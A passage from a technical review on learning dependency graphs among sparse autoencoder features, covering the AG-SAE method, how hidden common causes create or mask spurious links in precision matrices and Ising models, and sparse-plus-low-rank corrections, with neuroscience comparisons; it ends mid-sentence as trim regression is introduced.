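For a child $c$ and a candidate set $P$, the method first requires that all the parents usually fire when the child does. It then measures how well the parents jointly match what the child contributes to the SAE's reconstruction, which is its activation $z_c$ times its direction $d_c$:

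$$S(c,P) = 1 - \frac{E\big[\|z_c d_c - \sum_{p\in P} z_p d_p\|^2 \,\big|\, c \text{ fires}\big]}{E\big[\|z_c d_c\|^2 \,\big|\, c \text{ fires}\big]}$$

The set $P$ must score higher, by a fixed margin, than the null explanation that the child has no parents (which scores zero), every smaller set made from members of $P$, and every other candidate set of the same size. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which excludes children that merely copy their parents. The method then adds the sets that pass to the graph, starting with the highest-scoring, and skips any that would create a loop.

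A feature for references to appellants in litigation is an example of this competition. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, to words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and to terms for the parties in a lawsuit. All three were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child feature fired. The three parents together scored 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best single parent, 0.45 for the best pair and 0.46 for the best other set of three.

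Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on synthetic data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. It recovered all 24 parent sets and rejected 32 deliberately misleading candidates, including some that were merely correlated with the child. Two earlier methods, which allow only one parent per feature, each found two of the eight single parents and none of the pairs. However, the synthetic data suit AG-SAE well, since a child could fire only when all its parents did.

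When trained on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, AG-SAE left about 65% of its 30,720 features isolated, while 5,421 had one parent and 1,670 had several. On new data, 69.6% of a sample of the relations passed three checks: the dependence was still predictive, the child still added something, and a language model judged the relation meaningful from the features' labels. For a graph added to an ordinary SAE after training, with the same range of possible structures, the figure was 40.6%.

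Part of this advantage probably comes from training, because AG-SAE feeds the graph back into the SAE and adjusts the features to fit it. A separate comparison used a fixed SAE to isolate the effect of scoring whole sets. The share of multi-parent relations that remained predictive on new data rose from 34.8% with separately chosen edges to 66.1% with complete sets. Shen and colleagues also found that adding or removing AG-SAE's leading features changed the model's output more than doing the same with ordinary SAE features. Those interventions test the features' effects on the output, not the edges between features.

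The competition between parent sets can only include parents that are in the dictionary. In the synthetic test, AG-SAE had recovered all 24 features, so no parent was missing. AG-SAE can add some missing features during training. If the reconstruction error consistently points in one direction when a child and its parents are active, training adds a feature for that direction. This added 161 features in the second round of refinement and 12 in the fifth. A common cause at an unrecorded layer or token position could still go unnoticed, because the SAE can reconstruct the activations at layer 13 accurately without any record of what produced them.

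## Why do precision matrices and pairwise models fail when a common cause is hidden?

When a common cause is missing from the data, its influence appears in the precision matrix entries for the variables it drives. An exact formula gives the size of this effect.

### The marginalisation formula

Let $K$ be the precision matrix of all the variables, with the recorded ones ($O$) listed before the hidden ones ($H$):

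$$K = \begin{pmatrix} K_{OO} & K_{OH}\\ K_{HO} & K_{HH}\end{pmatrix}$$

The block $K_{OO}$ describes how the recorded variables depend on one another after adjustment for everything, including the hidden variables. This is the block a researcher would want. But the researcher can only invert the covariance matrix of the recorded variables, and the result is a different matrix:

$$\Omega = K_{OO} - K_{OH}K_{HH}^{-1}K_{HO}$$

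For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the formula follows from the joint density, which is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 x^\top K x)$. Completing the square in the hidden variables gives

$$x^\top K x = x_O^\top\big(K_{OO} - K_{OH}K_{HH}^{-1}K_{HO}\big)x_O + (x_H + m)^\top K_{HH}(x_H + m)$$

with $m = K_{HH}^{-1}K_{HO}x_O$. To get the distribution of the recorded variables alone, one integrates over $x_H$ (this step is called marginalisation). The second term then contributes the same constant whatever $x_O$ is, so only the first term remains, and the matrix in its brackets is $\Omega$. The formula itself is plain linear algebra and holds for any invertible covariance matrix, so it also applies to SAE features. Only the reading of a zero as conditional independence requires Gaussian data.

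With a single hidden variable $h$, each entry becomes

$$\Omega_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{K_{ih}K_{jh}}{K_{hh}}$$

Suppose that $h$ drives both $i$ and $j$ and that nothing else connects them. Then $K_{ij}$ is zero but $\Omega_{ij}$ is not, so the graph gets a spurious link. The same happens for every pair of variables that $h$ drives, so a hidden cause with $m$ recorded children can add as many as $m(m-1)/2$ links. *Latent Variable Graphical Model Selection via Convex Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky, 2012) concludes that, in general, $\Omega$ is usually not sparse even when $K_{OO}$ is, so the standard methods for learning sparse graphs are not useful when applied directly to the recorded variables. The paper also notes that the subtracted term has low rank if there are few hidden variables, which makes it possible to separate it from the sparse part.

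If A affects B only through an unrecorded component, the entry for A and B in $\Omega$ is also nonzero. That link is real, because the effect passes through no other recorded component. We therefore can't tell from the size of an entry whether a hidden variable transmits an effect from A to B or drives them both.

### Four components and one hidden cause

Suppose four SAE features respond to how strongly a text reads as French, a property $H$ that has no node in the graph. Let $H$ have variance 1, and let the features be $X_i = H + \varepsilon_i$ for $i = 1, \dots, 4$, where the noise terms are independent and also have variance 1. None of the features affects another. Each has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1, so every pairwise correlation is 0.5.

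The full precision matrix, with $H$ last, has no entries between the features:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&-1\\ 0&1&0&0&-1\\ 0&0&1&0&-1\\ 0&0&0&1&-1\\ -1&-1&-1&-1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The 5 in the corner consists of 1 for the variance of $H$ and 1 for each child. Leaving out $H$ subtracts $(-1)(-1)/5 = 0.2$ from every entry in the upper-left block:

$$\Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8&-0.2&-0.2&-0.2\\ -0.2&0.8&-0.2&-0.2\\ -0.2&-0.2&0.8&-0.2\\ -0.2&-0.2&-0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

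Every pair now has a partial correlation of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so the learned graph has all six possible links even though no pair is directly linked.

The partial correlation is lower than the correlation because the other two features are noisy measurements of $H$, and adjusting for them removes part of $H$'s influence. Each additional child adds another measurement. With $p$ children, the corner entry of $K$ is $p + 1$ and the partial correlation is $1/p$.

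| Children of the hidden cause | Pairs | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

A hidden cause with few recorded children can therefore add a few strong false links to the graph that look like real ones, while one with many recorded children can add many very weak false links. In the second case, the precision matrix is a real improvement on the correlation matrix, in which all 4,950 pairs still have a correlation of 0.5.

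The lasso's penalty doesn't easily remove the weak links, because it doesn't act on partial correlations directly. If the hundred features are scaled to variance 1 and the data are unlimited, all pairs are alike, so the graphical lasso has to treat them alike. It keeps every link if the penalty $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and removes every link if it is 0.5 or more. Removing links with a partial correlation of 0.01 therefore requires a penalty at least as large as the ordinary correlation of 0.5. A penalty that large would also remove a real link between two otherwise unconnected features with a correlation of 0.4.

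With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of each partial correlation is about 0.01, as large as the true value shared by all 4,950 links. The lasso then keeps some links and drops others largely at random, and a new sample produces a different selection. Some of the edges that changed between runs in the Gemma 2 27B feature graph could have done so for this reason, although near-duplicate features would have the same effect.

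Both errors can come from the same cause if its children respond to it unequally. Let $X_i = w_i H + \varepsilon_i$, and let $S$ be the sum of all the $w_k^2$. The partial correlation is then

$$\rho_{ij\cdot\text{rest}} = \frac{w_i w_j}{\sqrt{(1 + S - w_i^2)(1 + S - w_j^2)}}$$

If two of the hundred features have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1, the two have a partial correlation of 0.20, about thirty times the value for two features with a weight of 1. The graph would show one clear link between the two features that measure $H$ best, and the penalty might remove most of the evidence that anything else is involved.

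### A hidden cause can also remove a real link

The subtracted term can cancel a real link as well as create a false one. Take the four features again, but let features 1 and 2 now have a direct entry of $K_{12} = +0.2$, and leave the rest of $K$ unchanged. Because of the minus sign in the formula for partial correlation, a positive entry means that the two features oppose each other: given everything else, including $H$, their partial correlation is −0.2. After the omission of $H$, the entry is

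$$\Omega_{12} = 0.2 - \frac{(-1)(-1)}{5} = 0$$

In the precision matrix of the recorded data, the entry for this link is zero, while the other five pairs still have partial correlations of 0.25. The learned graph therefore includes five false links and omits the only real one.

The ordinary correlation between features 1 and 2 doesn't reveal their negative direct link. It is +0.2, because their shared dependence on $H$ outweighs that link. A researcher would see a positive correlation that disappears after adjusting for features 3 and 4, and would probably conclude that it was indirect. But if the direct link runs from 1 to 2, raising feature 1 by one unit lowers feature 2 by 0.2.

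The direct entry and the term subtracted for the hidden cause cancel exactly only by coincidence, but a penalty that sets small entries to zero can hide a link when they cancel only roughly. The subtraction can also reverse an entry's sign. If the direct entry is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the recorded entry is −0.1. The partial correlation is then 0.125, so two features that oppose each other appear to support each other. A hidden cause with many children of similar strength subtracts less from each entry, so it can mask or reverse only weak links.

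### The Ising model has the same problem

Switching from a Gaussian model to an Ising model, as Bhalla and colleagues did for binarised features of Llama 3.1 8B, changes the algebra but doesn't restore the missing variable. Let the recorded states be $s_i = \pm 1$ and add a hidden unit $t = \pm 1$, such as a topic that is present or absent. The hidden unit affects each feature with weight $w_i$, and there are no couplings between the features:

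$$p(s, t) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + t\sum_i w_i s_i\Big)$$

The distribution of the recorded features is the sum over the two values of $t$. Writing $q = \sum_i w_i s_i$,

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)\big(e^{q} + e^{-q}\big) = \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \log(2\cosh q)\Big)$$

For small weights, the new term has the expansion

$$\log\cosh q = \frac{q^2}{2} - \frac{q^4}{12} + \dots$$

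Since $s_i^2 = 1$, the first part equals a constant plus $\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j s_i s_j$, which has the same form as the couplings in an Ising model. The hidden unit therefore produces a coupling of about $w_i w_j$ between every pair of its children. The second part adds small corrections to these couplings, along with terms of the form $-2 w_i w_j w_k w_l\, s_i s_j s_k s_l$. A pairwise model has no terms like these, which involve four features.

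With four features of equal weight $w$, one can solve for the interactions exactly.

| Weight $w$ | Approximation $w^2$ | Exact coupling per pair | Exact four-way term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.036 | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.166 | −0.051 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.413 | −0.249 |

At low weights, the pairwise terms account for nearly all of the dependence, so a pairwise model would fit well but contain six couplings that don't exist. At a weight of 1, the four-way term is 60% as large as the couplings. A pairwise model can only account for that term by changing its couplings, so they will not match the exact ones either.

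Three-way terms appear when the hidden unit is usually off, as most topics are. Adding a term $ct$ to the exponent, with $c$ negative, makes $t = -1$ the more common state. To leading order, the coupling between two features becomes $w_i w_j/\cosh^2 c$, and any three features acquire a joint term of

$$-\frac{2\tanh c}{\cosh^2 c}\,w_i w_j w_k$$

This is positive for negative $c$. If the hidden unit is rarely on, the three-way term is about $2w_k$ times the coupling between $i$ and $j$, so it is negligible only if the weights are small.

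The interactions that appear between recorded variables also depend on the type of hidden variable. di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, study networks in which recorded binary units connect only to hidden units. Summing out Gaussian hidden units gives couplings of exactly $\sum_\mu w_{i\mu}w_{j\mu}$ between recorded units $i$ and $j$, where $\mu$ runs over the hidden units, and no higher-order terms. The rank of this coupling matrix is then at most the number of hidden units, as *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2019) points out. The same limit applies to the subtracted term in the precision matrix. Binary and other non-linear hidden units produce interactions of every order.

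A hidden common cause is hardest to detect in the Gaussian case, because the recorded units have exactly the distribution they would have if the couplings between them were real. No test on observational data from those units alone could distinguish couplings from shared inputs. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) describes these as two ways to account for the same correlations.

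Non-linear hidden units leave higher-order interactions as traces, but these may be weak. Di Sarra and Roudi calculated the interactions that arise when the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, and found that higher-order interactions were generally weaker than lower-order ones. The main exception was a hidden unit with an exponential response, for which interactions can grow with their order if the weights are large enough. The calculation assumes random weights, and real features may depend on their common causes in a more organised way.

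The derivation also gives little reason to expect that Ising couplings can generally distinguish features of one continuous concept from features whose concepts merely co-occur, as Bhalla and colleagues hoped they could. A hidden unit produces couplings of about $w_i w_j$ whether it represents a position on the temperature scale or the topic of weather reports. It can also produce negative couplings, because features that respond to opposite ends of the scale have weights of opposite sign.

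The method could still work in practice if topics affect many recorded features and concepts only a few. The couplings from a topic would then be weak, for the same reason that partial correlations are lower among a hundred children than among four. In the Ising example with $w = 0.5$, the coupling falls from 0.217 with two children to 0.166 with four. But the couplings would differ only in strength, so a topic with few recorded features would look just like a concept.

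### Common input in recordings of neurons

Neuroscientists have long faced this problem because they usually record only a small part of a circuit. They call it the common input problem, in which two recorded neurons fire together because an unrecorded one excites both. *Toward reliable machine learning models for neural circuit inference* (2026) still lists shared input among the frequent causes of correlated activity.

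Ising models became popular in this field because they fit well. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* reports that a pairwise model captured about 90% of the multi-information in groups of ten retinal cells. Multi-information is the amount by which dependence between the cells reduces the entropy of their joint activity. The paper notes that the model makes no assumption about what causes the correlations, so the good fit is not evidence of connections between the cells. Later recordings from neighbouring parasol cells in the primate retina indicate that direct coupling between them is weak and their shared input is strong.

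*An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (Macke, Opper and Bethge, 2010) shows how well a pairwise model can fit when all the dependence comes from common input. The neurons in the paper's model have no connections with each other. They receive correlated Gaussian inputs, and each fires if its input is above a threshold. When the firing probability and pairwise correlation are both 0.1, an Ising model accounts for 98.7% of the multi-information among five neurons, but only 57% in very large populations.

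A pairwise model can therefore fit a small group well even when there are no direct links. A poor fit in a large group is more informative, since it shows that pairwise interactions alone can't explain the activity, and common input is one possible cause. Macke and colleagues also found that the mismatch depends strongly on how correlated the neurons are. In groups of five, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.1 made the part that the pairwise model misses about ten times as large. For large populations, the Ising model stays close to the common-input model when neurons fire about half the time, but not necessarily at other rates. SAE features fire much less often, so the mismatch could be large for them, though the calculation assumes that all neurons have the same firing rate and correlations.

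The distribution of the common input also affects how far a circuit's activity departs from a pairwise model. *When Do Microcircuits Produce Beyond-Pairwise Correlations?* (2010) fitted pairwise models to simple simulated circuits and found larger departures when the input distribution had two peaks, so that inputs tended to be either high or low, than when it had one. By analogy, a topic that is either present or absent should be easier to notice than a property that varies by degrees, such as formality. *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (2013) found strong higher-order correlations from common input in a more realistic model, where each neuron accumulates input over time before it fires, so the effect doesn't depend on an instantaneous threshold.

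### How hidden neurons distort measured interactions

Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, consider directed interactions, where neuron $r'$ affects neuron $r$ a short time later. They approximate the interaction that an experimenter would measure when some neurons are hidden:

$$J^{\text{eff}}_{r,r'} = J_{r,r'} + \sum_{h,h'} J_{r,h}\,\Gamma_{h,h'}\,J_{h',r'}$$

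The first term is the true connection. The second represents a signal that leaves $r'$, enters the hidden part of the network at $h'$, travels through it to $h$ and reaches $r$. The response function $\Gamma_{h,h'}$ includes all the routes from $h'$ to $h$ through hidden neurons. As in the precision matrix formula, a correction through the hidden variables is added to the true entry, but here the correction follows the direction of the connections.

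In simulated networks of 1,000 neurons, where each possible connection existed with a probability of 0.2, the amount by which hidden neurons distorted the measured interactions depended on how connection strengths scale with the number of neurons $N$. If strengths shrink in proportion to $1/N$, the hidden neurons have almost no effect. If they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as experiments on cultured neural tissue suggest, the typical error can reach about half the size of a typical true connection. In that case, the error depends on the fraction of neurons recorded rather than their number, so recording the same fraction of a larger network doesn't reduce it.

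When only three of 1,000 neurons were recorded, measured interactions appeared between pairs that had no connection. Of the four real connections, three changed only slightly, but the fourth, which was purely excitatory, appeared to turn inhibitory after a short time. In a smaller example, Brinkman and colleagues built two circuits with different wiring and nearly identical measured interactions, so even error-free measurements wouldn't identify the circuit.

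Most of this distortion reflects effects that $r'$ really has on $r$ through unrecorded intermediates, rather than confounding, because the correction term needs a path from $r'$ to $r$. Common input enters their model separately, as noise that reaches several recorded neurons at once, and their approximation leaves this noise out. They warn that averaging over the noise would generate new interactions, and that a fit that ignores it could wrongly attribute its effects to connections between the recorded neurons.

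Brinkman and colleagues point out that hidden paths in a purely feedforward network can create only forward interactions, not interactions within a layer or backwards. A transformer's forward pass is feedforward in this sense, so hidden paths cannot explain edges between features of the same activation vector.

Hidden inputs don't always prevent accurate inference. *Inferring and validating mechanistic models of neural microcircuits based on spike-train data* tested three inference methods on simulated networks with 20 of 1,000 neurons recorded. All three performed well when the connection probability was 0.1, but the task was harder at 0.3, where the recorded neurons share more of their hidden inputs. Language models may also be a difficult case, because all components at a token position read from the same residual stream.

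### Why more data and shuffled controls do not help

More data does not remove the spurious entries in $\Omega$, because they are part of the true precision matrix of the recorded variables and a good estimator converges to them. In the four-feature example, 1,000 independent samples give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.31 for each partial correlation. A million samples narrow it to about 0.248 to 0.252, so the researcher becomes more certain of a link that doesn't exist. With a hundred children, a million samples put each of the 4,950 weak partial correlations about ten standard errors from zero.

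Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, demonstrated this in a simulated network of 50 neurons, designed as a worst case. In the network, 16 neurons had no connections with each other but received many common inputs from the other 34. They recorded only the 16, for 500 million time steps, and fitted the model by maximum likelihood. The estimate contained many connections among the 16, none of which existed. When they spread the same number of observations at random over all 50 neurons, the estimate for the 16 was good, so the errors came from leaving the other 34 unrecorded.

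Resampling also fails, because every new sample contains the same hidden cause. At 1,000 samples, the partial correlation of 0.25 is more than eight standard errors from zero, so a significance test would detect all six spurious links in practically every run and miss the masked link between features 1 and 2 just as consistently. Resampling does remove links that are weak compared with the sampling error, including many of those from a cause with a hundred children, but it also discards weak real links and keeps strong spurious ones. Testing the graph's predictions on new text has the same limitation, because features that share a cause do help predict each other.

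A shuffled control fails because shuffling removes the influence of $H$ along with every other dependence. In the four-feature example, the shuffled data would produce almost no links, so the estimated share of false links would be close to zero, even though all six links in the original data are spurious.

A control that tests for a direct link between two features would have to remove the link and leave the influence of the common cause intact. In the four-feature example, shuffling each feature only among tokens with the same value of $H$ would do this. But the researcher would need a record of $H$, and could then have added $H$ to the table instead.

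## Can the effect of hidden causes be separated from direct links?

The marginalisation formula expresses the precision matrix of the recorded variables as a difference of two terms. The first is sparse if each component has few direct links, and the second has low rank if there are few hidden variables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use these two properties to pull the terms apart without any record of the hidden variables. They write

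$$\Omega = S - L$$

where $S$ is the block $K_{OO}$ and $L$ is the subtracted term, whose rank is at most the number of hidden variables. The nonzero off-diagonal entries of $S$ are the edges of the corrected graph.

### The convex programme

With real data, both matrices have to come from the sample covariance matrix, written here as $\hat\Sigma$. The estimate solves

$$\min_{S,\,L}\; -\log\det(S-L) + \text{tr}\big((S-L)\hat\Sigma\big) + \lambda\big(\gamma\|S\|_1 + \text{tr}(L)\big)$$

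$$\text{subject to } S - L \succ 0, \quad L \succeq 0$$

The first two terms are the negative Gaussian log-likelihood from the graphical lasso, with $S-L$ as the precision matrix. They keep the estimate close to the data. The norm $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $S$, and penalising it sets many of them to zero. The trace of $L$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it sets many eigenvalues to zero and keeps the rank low. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the two penalties, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily direct links are penalised relative to hidden variables.

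The first constraint makes $S-L$ a valid precision matrix. The second requires $L$ to have no negative eigenvalues, which is always true of the term that marginalisation subtracts. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Even if the split into $S$ and $L$ is perfect, infinitely many sets of hidden variables produce the same $L$, so the method can count hidden variables but not identify them. $L$ also includes causal links that run through an unrecorded component, so these are removed from $S$ along with the confounding. $S$ can also have an edge between two components that only share an effect, as any precision matrix can.

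### The four-component example by hand

In the earlier example, a hidden property $H$ drives four features, and their precision matrix has 0.8 on the diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else. With unlimited data and a tiny $\lambda$, the likelihood forces $S-L$ to equal this matrix, and the penalties determine only how it is split into $S$ and $L$.

Since the four features are interchangeable, it is enough to consider an $L$ with the same value $b$ in every entry. $S$ then has $0.8+b$ on the diagonal and $b-0.2$ elsewhere. For $b$ between 0 and 0.2, the penalty is

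$$\gamma\big[4(0.8+b) + 12(0.2-b)\big] + 4b = 5.6\gamma + (4-8\gamma)\,b$$

If $\gamma$ is above one half, the penalty falls as $b$ grows, so the solution is $b=0.2$. $S$ is then the identity matrix, which correctly has no links. If $\gamma$ is below one half, the solution is $b=0$, and all six false links stay.

The same calculation for a separate group of $m$ interchangeable components gives a threshold of

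$$\gamma > \frac{1}{m-2}$$

The programme attributes the group's dependence to a hidden cause when $\gamma$ is above the threshold, and reports direct links between all the members when $\gamma$ is below it. If a hidden cause has only two children, no value of $\gamma$ is high enough, so the programme always reports a direct link.

A group of $m$ components that all directly support one another with equal strength can have exactly the same precision matrix as $m$ children of a hidden cause. The programme separates the two cases only by the size of the group. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it attributes a group of more than 12 to a hidden cause and a smaller group to direct links.

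Four variables are too few for a unique answer even if the researcher knows there is exactly one hidden cause. All three splits in this table reproduce the same matrix.

| Diagonal of $L$ | Rank of $L$ | Off-diagonal entries of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | all six are −0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | none |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | +0.2 for features 1 and 2, −0.1 for features 3 and 4 |

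The last two rows both have one hidden cause. If the third row were true, the programme would return either the second row, missing both real links, or, at a low $\gamma$, the first row, adding four false links. A fifth child of $H$ with no direct links would rule out the third row, because its dependence on each of the other four determines how strongly $H$ drives each of them.

The example with a masked link has the same difficulty. There, the hidden cause cancelled a direct entry of +0.2 between features 1 and 2 and produced false links between the other five pairs. With $\gamma=1$, the programme removes only the false link between features 3 and 4. It uncovers the real link with the correct sign, but with an entry of 0.089 instead of 0.2, and it shrinks the other four false entries from −0.2 to −0.067. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks them further but never to zero. With a fifth child and any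 $\gamma$ above 1, the programme recovers the true $S$ exactly.

### When the split is unique

In *Discussion*, a comment published with the paper, Wainwright (2012) describes this lack of a unique split as a major challenge that doesn't arise in graph learning without hidden variables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues identify two ways it can happen. If a hidden cause affects only a few components, $L$ is itself sparse and looks like direct links. If direct links are dense among some components, that part of $S$ looks like the effect of a hidden cause.

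They measure the first problem with $\xi$ and the second with $\mu$:

$$\xi = \max_{N \in T(L),\;\|N\|_2 \le 1} \|N\|_\infty, \qquad \mu = \max_{N \in \mathcal{S},\;\|N\|_\infty \le 1} \|N\|_2$$

Here $\|N\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of a matrix and $\|N\|_2$ is its largest singular value. $T(L)$ contains the directions in which $L$ can change, to first order, without changing rank. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the matrices that are zero wherever $S$ is zero. A small $\xi$ means the hidden causes spread their influence over many components. For $r$ hidden variables and $p$ recorded ones, $\xi$ can be as low as about $\sqrt{r/p}$, and it reaches 1 if the influence of some combination of hidden variables falls on a single component. A small $\mu$ means the direct links do not concentrate on a few components. $\mu$ is at most the number of nonzero entries in the fullest row of $S$, counting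 the diagonal.

If $\mu\xi < 1/2$, no small change to $S$ and $L$ gives another valid split. For one hidden cause that affects all $p$ components equally, $\xi$ is $2\sqrt{p-1}/p$, which is 0.87 for four components and 0.20 for a hundred. If the direct links form a ring, so that each component has two links, $\mu$ is 3 and the condition holds only with at least 143 components. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since five components were enough in the example above.

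With finite data, the guarantee needs a stricter version of this condition and an assumption, similar to one used for the lasso, that the true links do not resemble absent ones too closely. The number of samples $n$ must be at least of order $p/\xi^4$. The smallest nonzero entry of $S$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{p/n}/(\xi\mu)$, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $L$ at least of order $\sqrt{p/n}/\xi^3$. With suitable $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, the programme then finds the correct links, their signs and the correct number of hidden variables with probability above $1-2e^{-p}$. The number of hidden variables can grow in proportion to $p$ if the number of links per component stays bounded and the hidden influence is spread almost as evenly as possible.

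Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the programme on simulated data with 36 recorded variables. In two models, the direct links formed a ring, with two or three hidden variables. In a third, they formed a six-by-six grid, with one hidden variable. Each hidden variable affected a random 80% of the recorded ones. Given enough samples, the programme recovered the structure, in agreement with the theory. These models do not satisfy $\mu\xi<1/2$, so the method can work outside the range the theory covers. However, hidden variables that each affect 80% of the recorded variables are close to the best case for the method.

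They also applied the method to the monthly stock returns of 84 companies from 1990 to 2007. The resulting model had five hidden variables and 135 links, while an ordinary sparse model had 646 links. The model with hidden variables had fewer parameters in total (639 against 730) and still fitted the sample covariance more closely (a divergence of 17.7 against 44.4). Some of its strongest links joined obvious pairs, such as AT&T and Verizon. Stock returns suit the method because the whole market moves together.

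### Objections and replies

The paper was published with several comments, and some commenters questioned whether the links in the stock example are reliable. Lauritzen and Meinshausen (2012), in *Discussion*, replaced the trace penalty with a fixed number of hidden variables. Their algorithm alternates between filling in the hidden variables' statistics and running the graphical lasso. It found 136 links, 77 of which were also in the original graph, and the two methods agreed on the three strongest. But when they refitted their model to 2,000 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the same data), only 28 links appeared in more than half of the samples. They did not run this check on the original method but suspected that its results would be similar. Some instability is to be expected with 216 months of data for 84 companies.

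In *Rejoinder*, Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012) called the results of this alternative promising. They pointed out that such algorithms can stop at different solutions depending on where they start, whereas their own method comes with a guarantee.

A more serious objection is that allowing for hidden variables may require many more samples even when there are none. Candés and Soltanolkotabi (2012), in *Discussion*, read the theorem as saying that the method needs very roughly $d^4p$ samples, where $d$ is the largest number of links at any component. Without hidden variables, about $d^2\log p$ samples are enough for a sparse model. For 131,000 features with ten links each, and ignoring constants, the two figures are 1.3 billion samples and about 1,200. They asked whether the method could adapt to need few extra samples when nothing is hidden. Chandrasekaran and colleagues replied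 that this might be impossible, since ruling out any influence of hidden variables may require far more than $\log p$ samples. They also considered a sample size of order $p$ unavoidable for an accurate estimate of $L$, but left open whether estimating $S$ alone could need less.

Ren and Zhou (2012), in *Discussion*, argued that the required signal strengths are also too high. They proposed first estimating a sparse precision matrix, keeping only its large entries as links, and then extracting the low-rank part from what remains. This can detect links of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{p/n}$. According to the rejoinder, the improvement depends on the strict assumption that every entry of $L$ is small enough to resemble sampling noise. The hundred-child example comes closer to meeting this assumption than the four-child one, since each entry of $L$ is only about 0.01. Even there,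 the assumption would fail with a large enough sample, because the entries of $L$ would stand out from the noise.

Two other comments, one by Christophe Giraud and Alexandre Tsybakov and the other by Ming Yuan, reached opposite conclusions about whether including hidden variables improves the fit. The rejoinder suggests that they disagreed because their simulations differed. Yuan's hidden variables affected many recorded ones, whereas Giraud and Tsybakov apparently picked theirs at random from a network in which most variables had few links. If this is right, the method helps when hidden causes affect many recorded variables but adds little when they affect only a few.

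The rejoinder also notes that a limit on the number of links per component applies to each row of the matrix separately, so a method can impose it one component at a time, as nodewise LASSO does. Low rank, however, is a property of the whole matrix, so any method that estimates $L$ without further assumptions must consider all components together.

### A test on cortical neurons

Neuroscience is a natural application because cortical neurons have many local connections and also receive input from elsewhere. In *Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits*, Yatsenko, Josić and colleagues (2015) recorded calcium signals from the visual cortex of sedated mice. Each recording covered nearly all of the 150 to 350 cells in a small volume of tissue. They looked at correlations in how the cells' responses varied between repetitions of the same stimulus, so that the stimulus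 would not act as a common cause.

They compared five estimates of the covariance matrix:

| Estimate | Source of correlations that it assumes | Extra loss compared with sparse plus hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | no assumption | 0.039 |
| Shrunk towards zero correlation | mostly noise | 0.0016 |
| Low rank plus diagonal | hidden inputs only | 0.0029 |
| Sparse precision matrix | direct links only | 0.0059 |
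| Sparse plus hidden | both | 0 |

The losses are median differences over 27 recordings from 14 mice, in nats per cell per time bin. Yatsenko and colleagues calculated them by cross-validation, testing each estimate against the covariance of trials not used to fit it. The combined model did significantly better than every other estimate.

The second-best estimate, though, shrinks all correlations towards zero and assumes no structure. Yatsenko and colleagues warn that even a model with the wrong kind of dependence can improve prediction, because any simplification reduces the effect of sampling noise. In simulations, the estimate with the correct structure performed best, both for Gaussian data and for binary data from Ising models. This makes their interpretation more credible, but the true structure in the simulations was always among the candidates.

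The corrected graph looked very different from the raw correlations. In one recording of 292 cells, 7.2% of the pairs had a direct interaction, about 21 per cell. Yatsenko and colleagues then took the same number of pairs with the strongest raw correlations, and only 27.7% of these had an interaction. The raw correlations were mostly positive, but 28.7% of the interactions were negative, and most of the negative ones joined cells with a low raw correlation. Hidden input could produce this pattern by masking inhibition, as the hidden cause masked a negative link in the four-feature example.

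The interactions were also partly consistent with known anatomy. In the five recordings with the most interactions, cells less than 25 micrometres apart were 3.2 times as likely to have a positive interaction as cells more than 150 micrometres apart. Positive interactions were also more common between cells that prefer similar orientations. Negative interactions were less selective, as inhibitory connections in the cortex are. Yatsenko and colleagues did not compare the graph with the actual synapses of the recorded cells, and they note that the penalty can exaggerate these patterns by removing weak interactions.

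In the 292-cell recording, the low-rank part had rank 72, or about one hidden variable for every four cells, which is far more than a few shared inputs. With so many, some probably capture direct connections, non-linear effects or slow changes in brain state, and the guarantee gives little assurance that the remaining links are correct.

### Capping the leading components before regression

A less computationally intensive approach is to reduce the influence of hidden causes on the data before searching for links. A hidden cause that drives many components makes them vary together, so it tends to dominate the leading principal components. One could subtract these. Yatsenko and colleagues subtracted the first principal component from their raw signals to reduce noise from small tissue movements. But subtraction also discards whatever real links contribute to that component.

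Trim regression, a method by the statisticians Domagoj Ćevid, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, caps the leading components instead of removing them. Its starting point is that a hidden cause biases the coefficients of a regression. If a component's values $y$ depend on the other components $X$ with true coefficients $\beta$, then

$$y = X(\beta + b) + \nu$$

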